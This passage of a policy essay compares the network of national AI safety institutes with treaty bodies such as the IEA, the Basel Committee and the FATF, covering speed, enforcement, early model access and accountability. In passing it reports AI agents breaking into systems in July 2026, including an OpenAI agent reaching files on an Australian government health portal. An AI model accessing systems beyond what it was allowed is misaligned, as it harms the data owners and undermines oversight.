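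The intervals aren't strictly comparable, because those for aviation and chemical weapons start when states could sign the text and so leave out the negotiations. Talks on chemical weapons continued through the 1980s, whereas the aviation conference in Chicago finished its convention in about five weeks. But treaty bodies can start work before their treaties take effect. A provisional aviation organisation was operating in 1945, and a preparatory commission trained chemical weapons inspectors while states were still ratifying. Waiting for ratification therefore delays the work less than the dates suggest, provided that governments are willing to fund a body that does not yet legally exist.

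### The energy agency that took eleven months

The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows that treaties are not always slow. On 12 December 1973, during the oil embargo, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed an "Energy Action Group" of oil-importing countries in a speech in London. Ministers from 13 of them met in Washington two months later. According to the IEA's official history, the options ranged from no new institution to a separate international agency, and the ministers left the choice open. From March to November, officials in Brussels drafted a treaty and a decision for the OECD's council to adopt. The council adopted the decision on 15 November 1974, and governments signed the treaty three days later.

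The treaty contained detailed rules for sharing oil in an emergency. It also gave members different voting weights and let them take most decisions by majority, although the OECD itself required unanimity.

The embargo helped, because it gave all the importing countries the same problem at the same time. But other countries have faced shared emergencies without founding anything in eleven months, and the agency's founders seem to have had several more specific advantages. The United States wanted the agency and offered to share part of its own oil supply in an emergency. The founders also put the agency inside the OECD, which gave them an experienced organisation to draw on, spared them from writing treaty clauses on matters such as legal personality and immunities, and avoided the appearance of a new bloc set up to confront the oil producers.

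Officials also had earlier work to build on. According to the IEA's founding decision, the OECD council had recommended oil stockpiling in 1971 and adopted a plan in 1972 for sharing oil among its European members in an emergency. The officials who negotiated the agency went on to run it. Etienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who chaired most of the Brussels talks, chaired the agency's governing board for its first two years.

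The founders were also lucky with France, which had rejected the outcome of the Washington conference and could have vetoed the OECD decision. Nobody was certain the decision would pass until shortly before the vote. France, Finland and Greece abstained, and France joined the agency in 1992.

The agency first used its collective emergency system in January 1991, during the Gulf War, according to the IEA's *History of the IEA*. That was more than 16 years after the treaty, and there had been a second oil shock in 1979. Not all of that time should count as delay, since members hope never to need an emergency system. But because of the long gap, we can learn little from the agency's quick start about how quickly its members would have carried out their obligations.

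### Basel: quick to meet, slow to apply

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany shook currency and banking markets. Within a year, the committee issued its first agreement, the Concordat, on which country's supervisors were responsible for a bank's foreign branches.

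Agreement on how much capital banks must hold was harder. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 accord, known as Basel I, required

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

where safer assets count for less in the total. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion therefore needed at least $8 billion of capital. A higher requirement makes a bank safer but usually makes its lending more expensive, so every government worried that its own banks would lose business to foreign ones.

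The dates below come mainly from the Basel Committee's own history.

| Rule | Starting point | Agreement | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordat on supervising foreign branches | First meeting, February 1975 | 1975 | No deadline in the committee's history |
| Basel I | Concern about falling capital, early 1980s | July 1988 | Due by the end of 1992; the committee confirmed in September 1993 that the main banks complied |
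| Basel II | First proposal, June 1999 | June 2004 | Members adopted it at different times |
| Basel III, main package | Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | December 2010 | Mostly phased in from 2013 to 2019 |
| Basel III, final rules | Work on risk calculations from 2011 | December 2017, with market risk rules in January 2019 | Due on 1 January 2023; still incomplete |

The Basel Committee's members needed more than 13 years from their first meeting to agree on a capital rule, Basel I. Almost every country with internationally active banks then adopted it, including many that had no seat on the committee.

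The final part of Basel III has gone much less well. By the end of September 2025, nearly three years after the deadline, around 80% of member jurisdictions had put the new credit and operational risk rules into effect, but fewer than 40% had done so for market risk (Basel Committee, 2025). Only about a third had fully applied all the revised standards, and neither Turkey nor India had any of them fully in effect (Risk.net, *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*).

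The United States has also been late. Its regulators first proposed rules in July 2023, six months after the deadline, and started again with a second proposal in March 2026 (Mondaq, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). If the vote takes place, the United States will have taken nine years to turn the 2017 agreement into domestic rules. The Basel Committee's schedule for checking whether members' rules match the agreed ones runs to 2030.

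The committee's decisions have no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own rules, with its own consultations and lobbying. Governments that sign a treaty face the hardest domestic argument before the body starts work. Members of a network can start without that argument, but they face a version of it every time they agree on something that costs money. A network is still faster when members mainly need to talk. If they need binding rules, it may only move the delay to the end, although treaty members may be delayed twice because they often have to pass national laws too.

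### Two new bodies of AI advice

Governments agreed to create a UN scientific panel on AI in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX (2026). The process took 21 months from agreement to first report, compared with 20 months from launch to first formal guidance for the institutes' Network.

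The UN, with more than 190 member states, was thus about as fast as a network of ten. It did not need a new treaty because it could add the panel to an existing organisation, much as the founders of the energy agency used the OECD. The panel's task was also easier in one respect, because its experts assess what is known about AI and its risks, so governments don't have to agree on how anyone should behave.

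The Financial Stability Board (FSB) moved faster. It brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and has a small secretariat in Basel. On 10 June 2026 it published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for banks and insurers that use AI, on topics such as who in a firm is accountable, how to test systems, and when a person must approve a decision. Public comment closed on 22 July, and the FSB published the final version on 15 October, about four months after the draft.

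In those months, the FSB's members strengthened the advice on AI agents and asked firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. They also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason like people. A treaty organisation would have struggled to revise a treaty in that time.

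### Did networks get the easier problems?

The FSB (2026) said that it did not intend the June draft as an international standard and had not designed it for the recent risks from frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI systems. Those risks are harder to address than the ones the draft covers. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about them in August, warning in particular about cyberattacks and calling on authorities to support the safe release of models (FSB, 2026), but his letter was not binding.

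Most of the 12 practices were also familiar, because they distil what leading financial firms were already doing (Mondaq, 2026). Firms with good risk controls can often extend the ones they have. The board had studied AI in finance in 2017 and again in 2024, so the four months came after nine years of intermittent work. Writing down good practice early can be useful, but the guidance is a poor comparison for a treaty that sends inspectors into chemical plants.

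Governments tend to use networks for sharing methods and treaties for obligations that are expensive or intrusive. If networks finish first, the reason may therefore be the tasks they are given rather than how they are organised. The best test would compare a network and a treaty organisation that were given the same job, but no such pair seems to exist.

The Basel Committee offers a partial substitute, because its legal basis stayed the same while its problems changed. Its members settled the Concordat in under a year but took five years over Basel II in a fairly calm period. After Lehman Brothers failed, they agreed on the much stricter main package of Basel III in 27 months. The difficulty of the problem and the pressure of a crisis both seem to have affected the committee's speed, but their effects can't be separated using one committee's history. Basel II, for instance, was a technically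 ambitious rewrite that would have taken time in any period.

The crisis effect also seems to wear off before members apply what they have agreed. Members completed the last Basel III rules nine years after Lehman's failure and were still applying them 17 years after it, when most ministers and many supervisors of 2008 had presumably left office. An AI body founded in response to public alarm could likewise lose that urgency before its members apply their agreements.

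Legal form still affects speed in two ways. Officials in a network can start immediately because there is no treaty to ratify, and they can correct guidance as soon as it goes out of date because there is no treaty text to amend. The second advantage is probably more valuable for AI testing, where a method can become misleading within a year. But a treaty body can also have some of this flexibility. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, without changing the convention, and a state that cannot comply must notify the organisation of the difference.

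In an IPS Journal article, a former chief of staff at the OECD argues that governments move quickly when they want to, citing the energy agency and the Financial Action Task Force. The article recommends deciding what an AI body needs to do and then giving it the experts and budget to do it. It also argues that the Basel Committee is hard to copy. The committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same job, while few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones have no power to investigate companies. Staff at the safety institutes come closer to sharing a profession, but Britain's institute can only ask for access to models, while the EU's AI Office can demand it.

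The same article shows the risk at the last stage. In 2021 countries agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal when he returned to the White House. The agreement had not come out of a crisis, and the United States, the largest economy, had not finished applying it when its government changed.

Supporters of an AI agency could compare the break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 to the 1973 oil shock, because the break-ins prompted governments to act, and the Norwegian and Finnish appeal followed within about two months. But in 1973 the United States proposed the new energy agency and had oil to share, whereas it now opposes an AI agency. France's abstention in 1974 left the energy agency without one oil importer, but a US abstention would leave an AI agency without most of the laboratories it was meant to inspect.

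## What can a network not make its members do?

The United States opposes a global agency for AI but has stayed in the institutes' Network, which requires very little of it. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to keep their newest models from the British institute, which coordinates the Network. No agreement among the members prevented this. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier described the underlying weakness in a 2009 article that disputed Slaughter's optimism about networks of regulators.

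### Verdier's objection

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), a summary of his own work, Verdier argues that networks solve problems when their members' interests converge. They struggle when a standard burdens some members more than others, or when a member can gain by breaking it.

Verdier argues that regulators can't pursue the best policy for the world if it hurts people at home, because they answer to ministers, legislators and courts, and the industry they supervise lobbies all of these. Diplomats with the same problem can trade a concession on fishing rights for one on banking, but bank supervisors can only trade concessions about banks. When they disagree over who should bear a cost, they tend to weaken the standard or accept the one that the most powerful members prefer. A regulator under pressure may then apply the standard loosely, and the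 network can't check or punish this. He expected many such standards to break down over time.

Verdier looked at networks in securities, competition and banking. Securities regulators in rich countries had helped one another pursue fraud, and competition authorities had cut inconsistencies and delays in the review of international mergers. Everyone involved gained. Slaughter quotes Joel Klein, a former head of antitrust enforcement in the United States, on the value of workshops where "frontline enforcers can meet one another and try to solve common practical problems", and Verdier would not have disputed this.

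The Basel Committee's first capital rule raised banks' capital in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the committee could do almost nothing to stop them. Verdier thought banks had essentially driven the next version, Basel II, which tied capital requirements more closely to their own methods of managing risk. Offshore financial centres were an even harder case, because many of them attract business with lax rules and lose money by cooperating.

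Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a reply on the same blog, gives networks qualified support. It argues that critics should compare networks with treaties and courts, whose rules states also break, rather than with perfect compliance. The UN and the Law of the Sea Convention, it says, have often been inactive because they include so many countries. It also argues that coordination has value, since people sign most contracts because both sides expect to gain. But it concedes that the Basel Committee and its sister networks had offered almost nothing during the financial crisis, and that the G20 had taken over.

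The comparison with treaties is fair, and the Basel Committee agreed on much stricter rules in 2010, after the G20's leaders called for them. But the reply doesn't show that networks can make a reluctant member accept a burden. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the easy part of cooperation is worth.

### Why hidden cheating pays

An example with invented numbers shows why the two kinds of problem differ. Suppose two governments each decide every year whether to make their companies hold back powerful models for safety testing. If both enforce the delay, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one does, the government that cheats gets 4 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. In any single year, a government does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, although both do better if they both enforce the delay than if neither does.

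Nobody has to enforce a common file format for test logs, because a government that departs from it only makes its own logs harder for others to read.

Meeting year after year makes cheating less attractive, because the cheated government can stop cooperating. But it has to notice first. Let δ be the value a government puts on next year's benefit relative to this year's, and let *k* be the number of years before the other side finds out and both governments stop enforcing the delay. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

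3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/3. A government that values next year at 70% of this year (δ = 0.7) should stay honest if the other side would catch it within three years, because 0.7³ is 0.343. If cheating would stay hidden for four years, δᵏ falls to 0.240 and cheating pays. Different benefits would move the threshold. The direction stays the same, though: slow detection makes the bargain harder to keep, and so does a short-sighted government.

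### What a central body adds

Inspectors can shorten the time to detection, and states usually need an organisation to employ them. Abbott and Snidal's *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998) identified centralisation and independence as the two properties that make such organisations useful. Centralisation means that joint work has a permanent structure and staff. Independence means that the staff can act within set limits without instructions from each member, and can be neutral between members.

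Neutrality matters most when members distrust one another. A government that would not admit American inspectors to a nuclear plant may admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, even if some of them are American. A Japanese or Kenyan ministry might doubt an American institute's favourable report on an American model but believe the same report from staff who work for all the members.

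*Low-Cost Institutions* (Abbott and Faude, 2020) applies the same ideas to informal bodies. It reports that networks of officials grew from 25 to 141 in three decades, while states deposited only 20 multilateral treaties with the UN between 2000 and 2010, down from about 35 in each earlier decade since 1950. Like Vabulas and Snidal, it describes informal bodies as low-cost but poor at holding members to their commitments. It concludes that treaty bodies are the better choice where states disagree strongly over who pays, where cheating is likely, and where cheating is hard to detect. But it adds that states often can't get a treaty body when relations are bad, and a low-cost body may then be the best available.

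The Proliferation Security Initiative is one example. States set it up in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. They did not amend the Law of the Sea Convention, so they gained no new authority to stop ships on the high seas, but they could still coordinate what they were already entitled to do.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), made the case for inspectors at the national level. Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan acknowledged that four was far too few, but they had the power to enter a mill, and the institutes' Network has no inspectors with a similar power.

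### Which of the institutes' tasks are matters of common practice?

Test methods are most like the file format. An evaluator who adopts a good method gets better results even if nobody else uses it, and gains more when others do. Members still have preferences, because whoever writes the first draft avoids having to change, but these differences are small enough to settle in a meeting. The same is true of shared software and incident definitions. All the Network's published achievements fall into this group.

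Sharing results and incident alerts is harder. A government that warns others about its own company's failure is embarrassed, while other countries get most of the benefit. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into files on an Australian government health data portal. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia and the United States both belong to the Network, but neither has promised to tell the other about such cases. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, so American officials should have more to pass on if they choose to.

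The American government can influence who sees most of the leading models before release, and the other members can offer its officials little in return except expertise. As Verdier would expect, an institute can't trade tariffs or military bases for access. Ministers can, so politicians tend to end up handling disputes over access instead of the network.

A slowdown creates the same incentives as the testing delay in the example above, but with far larger stakes. A network of evaluators also could not tell its members whether others were training models in secret.

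### The dispute over early access

The US government had begun to restrict foreign access before the British dispute. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so Anthropic had to disable the models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of the models' protections.

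Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The British institute had seen both models earlier. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access before release.

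In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

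Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The director, Sean Cairncross, was also among the officials who told the US centre to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

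The security reason is plausible. A model that can find weaknesses in software may find them in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those first. It is harder to believe that the policy was a general one, because the British institute had seen Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, and de Zoete wrote that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. American officials may have reviewed those models first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

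The known effect was small, since the British lost early access to only one model. More importantly, the request showed that American officials could interrupt agreements the institute had spent three years building with companies. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credits talks with the US government and the companies, including at the UN and at a gathering of developers that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland.

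Britain regained its access through ministers, with some help from the king. Its position as coordinator of the Network does not seem to have helped much. The other eight members gained nothing from the reversal, since the agreement covered only the British institute. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country dependent on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

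A treaty agency would not necessarily have done better. The White House could have sent the same request to companies with agency agreements, unless the United States had accepted a treaty duty to let them cooperate. Openly breaking that duty would have had consequences for the United States, whereas the request to withhold models from Britain broke no published commitment.

### What members hold back

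The British and American institutes also have their own reasons to keep information from the other members. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, proposed that they decide by asking whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether leaking it could make AI systems more capable or endanger national security. Under this proposal, if both answers are clearly no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Uncertain cases need a separate decision.

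| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute; standards for evaluations and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk forecasts; detailed test methods; results of tests, once a model is on the market |
| Keep from the Network for now | Access to unreleased models; test results before release; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights, the files that contain a trained model |

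Institutes hold back test results partly to keep the companies' trust. A developer who suspects that nine foreign governments will read the results may stop cooperating. Another reason is the risk of leaks, which can do harm even when the test methods stay secret, because a bare result can show a rival which line of research is promising. The institutes can't simply share the safety research and keep back the rest, because safety research often makes systems more reliable and therefore more useful.

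Sharing also benefits the two institutes. Companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and other institutes could take on some of the work. But Thurnherr notes that if everyone uses the same methods, everyone may make the same mistake, a risk that a secretariat keen on harmony might overlook. Some duplication is therefore healthy in a young field.

Thurnherr classed incident definitions as easy to share and detailed incident reports as among the hardest. A network's members could therefore agree on what counts as an incident and still not tell each other when one happens.

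A network might achieve more if some members worked in smaller groups. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States do so through the Five Eyes alliance, but a group of these four would exclude the network's other six members. Adan and colleagues also proposed a formal channel for secure exchange, and eventually an information clearing house. They pointed to the Financial Action Task Force's role in exchanges between the national units that receive reports of suspicious payments, although a separate body, the Egmont Group, runs the secure system those units use.

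A secure channel would prevent interception, but it would help less when a company objects to who receives the information or a government wants its own institute to know more than the others.

### China's absence

Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable models, but China is not in the Network. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, despite its importance and its apparent willingness to join international work on AI. They suggested admitting Chinese university centres, technical groups or prominent individuals as associate members or observers, who could join some projects but could not vote.

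Excluding China makes it easier for the members to talk. All ten might accept a Chinese colleague in a discussion of statistics, but probably not in one about a model's ability to break into power stations. Thurnherr's categories would also shrink if China joined, because leaks to a rival state are one of the main reasons for caution.

China's absence from the Network is only a modest loss for test methods. Anyone can read the Network's guidance, and many Chinese models are available to download, so institutes can test them without permission. The US centre did so in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That year, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes, so there is a body the Network could invite.

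For incident alerts and slowdowns, China's absence matters much more. An alert that doesn't reach China leaves a large part of the world's computers unprotected. American companies would also have a strong argument against any limit that bound only the members. The Network can't fix this by writing better guidance, and the American and Chinese governments have so far preferred to deal with each other directly.

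### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, which Trager takes as his model for AI, has changed money laundering laws around the world without a treaty behind it. It did this even though money laundering seems a poor subject for a network, because checking customers costs banks money and a country that skips the checks can attract deposits from countries that require them.

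G7 leaders meeting in Paris in July 1989 wanted a task force that would only assess existing cooperation against money laundering and propose improvements. By April 1990 its members had written 40 recommendations. The members renewed its mandate for limited periods until 2019, when ministers made it open-ended. Abbott and Faude count it among the informal bodies that states created even though the International Monetary Fund and the OECD were already available.

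The secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but the task force is not part of the OECD. The secretariat has grown from a handful of people to several dozen as members expanded the task force's remit to cover terrorist financing in 2001 and later the financing of weapons programmes. The International Monetary Fund, by comparison, employs about 3,000 people. The secretariat can stay fairly small because members do most of the work. They meet in full three times a year and send their own officials to review one another.

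In a peer review, officials from other countries read a country's laws and then visit it to question ministries, police and banks. They mark the country on each of the 40 recommendations and, since a reform in 2013, on 11 measures of whether its system gets results. All members discuss the draft before publication. Nine regional bodies organise similar reviews for countries without a seat.

Members have used this procedure against one another. Turkey joined in 1991 and still had no law against money laundering in 1996, when the other members publicly told their banks to take special care with Turkish business. The Turkish parliament passed one within about two months. In 2000 members threatened to suspend Austria over its anonymous savings accounts, and Austria agreed to abolish them. The institutes' Network has no comparable procedure, because no member has promised anything specific enough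 for the others to complain about.

In June 2000 the members published their first list of "non-cooperative" countries and territories, with 15 names. There is now a grey list of countries that have agreed to fix serious defects while others monitor them, and a black list of countries that face a call for extra checks or countermeasures. In 2025 the black list consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have all been on the grey list while they were members.

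Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank with customers in a listed country can expect more questions from its supervisor, and mistakes can be expensive. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that included letting Mexican drug money through. The cheapest response for a bank is often to charge more, ask for more documents or drop the customer. This hurts the listed country even though no government has imposed sanctions on it.

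*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that countries on the list made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. In Thailand, which passed a law on terrorist financing in 2013 after three years on the list, Morse traced the pressure to banks and investors. Listing isn't random, so some of these countries might have reformed anyway. But *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), by two International Monetary Fund economists, gives some support to the idea that the pressure comes through banks. It estimates that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. That is a very large effect, and an earlier study of offshore financial centres found no clear one.

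### What the lists achieve and whom they hurt

Countries often adopt the laws without getting the results. The task force's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted the recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but countries scored much lower on effectiveness. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking for help setting up an untraceable company. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for the proof of identity that the recommendations require. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure, followed the rules better than firms in rich countries.

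The United States shows how far power protects a member. Its 2016 review gave it the lowest mark for transparency about company ownership. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The country's marks on other subjects keep it well clear of the lists. Even if it were grey-listed, banks in London or Singapore would be unlikely to treat it as they treat a grey-listed Thailand.

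Small countries have had less protection. None of the 15 places on the 2000 list had a seat in the task force, and most were small, such as Nauru, Niue and Dominica. In Verdier's reading of such cases, published on Opinio Juris, cooperation with offshore centres depended on coercion by powerful countries acting through bodies like the task force. So the task force is a smaller exception to his theory than it first seems. Its members worked around its lack of enforcement powers, but they needed the influence of the largest financial markets to do it.

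Banks can also overreact. Many rely on correspondents, which are larger foreign banks that hold accounts for them and make their payments abroad. The number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, partly because of low profits and sanctions, and the Caribbean and the Pacific islands were among the places that worried most. In 2014 the task force told banks that its standards did not require them to drop whole classes of customers. But a bank loses little by leaving a small market, even though its exit may seriously harm people who depend on it for money from relatives abroad.

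An AI version would need somebody to do what the banks did. Cloud providers, insurers and large corporate customers might do it if they came to treat a bad review as a sign of risk. But banks took notice largely because American and European supervisors could punish them, and the American government now opposes global control of AI. The task force also took 11 years to publish its first list. Peer review would be easier for the institutes to copy than the lists. It could begin, for example, by checking whether a member's evaluators follow the guidance that all the institutes agreed on in July.

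### Are networks unaccountable clubs?

When a network's list can shrink a country's economy, it matters who chose the people who draw it up. The international lawyer Philip Alston objected in 1997 that government networks move decisions from fairly open institutions to ministers and officials, and leave legislatures out. Officials can agree on a text abroad and then present it at home as the international standard, even though no elected body has debated it.

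*Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) supports part of this charge. Roger draws on a dataset of formal and informal organisations created since 1950 to argue that states often choose informal ones because they let independent officials in powerful countries keep control of their foreign dealings and help politicians get round opponents at home. Speed and flexibility would then be only part of the explanation.

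Abbott and Faude see the same low visibility as useful when leaders are hostile to one another, because officials may still be able to cooperate on technical matters that the public hardly notices. The institutes' Network may have benefited from this, since the US centre has kept taking part under an administration that rejects global governance. But Abbott and Faude note that capable leaders who want to stop such cooperation can find it and block it.

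Slaughter's main reply to the critics, in *A New World Order*, is that members of government networks stay answerable at home. A regulator who makes a bad agreement abroad still answers to the same minister, courts and legislature. Slaughter wanted governments to strengthen this accountability by making foreign cooperation an official part of regulators' jobs and requiring them to report on it. She also wanted networks to publish more, legislators to form their own networks, and members to listen to weaker countries as equals.

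The dispute over early access offers some evidence for this reply. The British institute's director had to answer a parliamentary committee, and so the public got official confirmation that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. The Network could not have forced that disclosure. But domestic accountability depends on the quality of each country's institutions, and the US centre no longer publishes its research. Domestic accountability also does nothing for people in countries outside the Network, such as the islanders whose banks left.

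Benner, Reinicke and Witte took a different view in a 2004 article on networks that include companies and campaign groups. They thought no single body could hold such a network to account the way voters hold a government to account, and proposed combining several partial checks. Professional peers can criticise poor work, the public can damage reputations, funders can withdraw money, markets can react, and courts can enforce whatever law applies.

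Some kinds of pressure work better than others on members of the institutes' Network. Peer criticism works well, as the first joint test showed. Public reputation works less well because outsiders learn little about how members make decisions. Funders and courts have almost no influence over members because the Network has no common budget and its members have made no binding promises.

The criticism that the Network is a club matters less while the Network only gives advice that evaluators can ignore. It would matter more if members began to grade countries, or if governments wrote the Network's methods into law. Agendas, minutes and written decision-making rules would partly address this criticism at little cost, though someone would have to maintain them.

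## Why might a small secretariat grow into a bureaucracy?

If the institutes hired someone to write the Network's agendas and minutes, they would have a secretariat of one. A government that distrusts central bodies may worry that this post will grow into a bureaucracy. A secretariat can grow in size (its staff and budget), scope (the range of problems it works on) and autonomy (how far its staff can follow their own preferences). These don't always grow together.

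### Size, scope and autonomy

*Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* (Heldt and Schmidtke, 2017) compiles staff and budget figures for six well-known organisations from their founding to 2015.

| Organisation | Permanent staff at the start | Permanent staff in 2015 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization, including its forerunner GATT | 10 | 645 | 65 times |
| World Bank | 72 | More than 15,000 | Over 200 times |
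| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 100 | 2,611 | 26 times |
| World Health Organization | 259 | 6,233 | 24 times |
| UNESCO | 600 | 1,734 | 3 times |
| European Union, including its forerunner | 2,141 | 34,705 | 16 times |

All six secretariats in the sample grew, although the IMF, UNESCO and the World Health Organization lost staff during the 2000s. The sample leaves out those that stayed tiny or closed, so it probably overstates the growth of a typical secretariat.

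The trade body grew from ten people to 645, but its work grew faster as its members negotiated rules on many more subjects. Heldt and Schmidtke think it became weaker on individual tasks because its staff and money did not keep up.

Scope is harder to measure, because founding documents change little while the work changes a lot. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) instead uses job advertisements, which describe what new staff will do. It covers 630,500 of them, placed by 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. UNESCO's formal responsibility for education has stayed the same since its founding, but education's share of its advertised work fell.

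Autonomy is hardest to measure, partly because it is easy to confuse with discretion. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), say that staff have discretion when members set a goal and leave the method to them, while autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after members set up their controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

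### Why members can't watch everything

Hawkins and colleagues use principal-agent theory, which economists developed for relationships such as that between a client and a lawyer. The principal gives the agent authority to act for it and can take that authority back. The agent may do less work than it should (shirking) or steer policy towards its own preferences (slippage). Principals can choose agents carefully, check their work and punish them, but this takes time and money. Hawkins and colleagues therefore call some autonomy "an unavoidable by-product of imperfect control".

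As a group grows, each member has less reason to check how its secretariat spends money. Suppose a secretariat wastes $500,000 a year and its members share the budget equally. With ten members, each loses $50,000, which is less than the salary of an official who might find the waste. With twenty members, each loses $25,000. All the members would benefit if one of them checked, but none would save enough to justify hiring the official alone.

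Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu, in *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2003), looked for this effect in 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001. Staff numbers rose by 3.2% a year on average and the number of member states by 2.5%. Over the whole period, that means about five times as many staff for three and a half times as many members. The ratio of the two growth rates is

3.2 ÷ 2.5 = 1.28

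so a 10% increase in membership went with roughly 13% more staff.

Poor supervision could explain a ratio above 1, but so could extra tasks, which Vaubel and colleagues tried to allow for in their estimates. Having more members can also add work. If a secretariat only sent every member the same report, its work would grow in proportion to membership, giving a ratio of 1. Settling differences between pairs of members would give a ratio of about 2, because that work grows with the number of pairs. A well-run secretariat that mostly sent reports and settled a few differences could therefore have a ratio of 1.28 without waste.

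Hawkins and colleagues don't think international staff are inherently harder to control than national officials. Heldt et al. (2022) note in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* that governments strengthened oversight as they gave international bodies more authority and resources, partly because they thought some staff had overstepped their mandates.

The institutes' own evaluators could read a secretariat's draft on test methods and spot a bad argument within an hour. The institutes would have much more trouble judging how the secretariat's staff handled confidential incident reports or secret test questions, because most members would not see the material.

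### How staff come to serve their procedures

Principal-agent theory doesn't explain what staff want. Studies of national bureaucracies often assume that officials want bigger budgets. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) doubt that this assumption is enough to explain officials' behaviour, pointing out that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations. Barnett and Finnemore think professional training and office culture often matter more than money.

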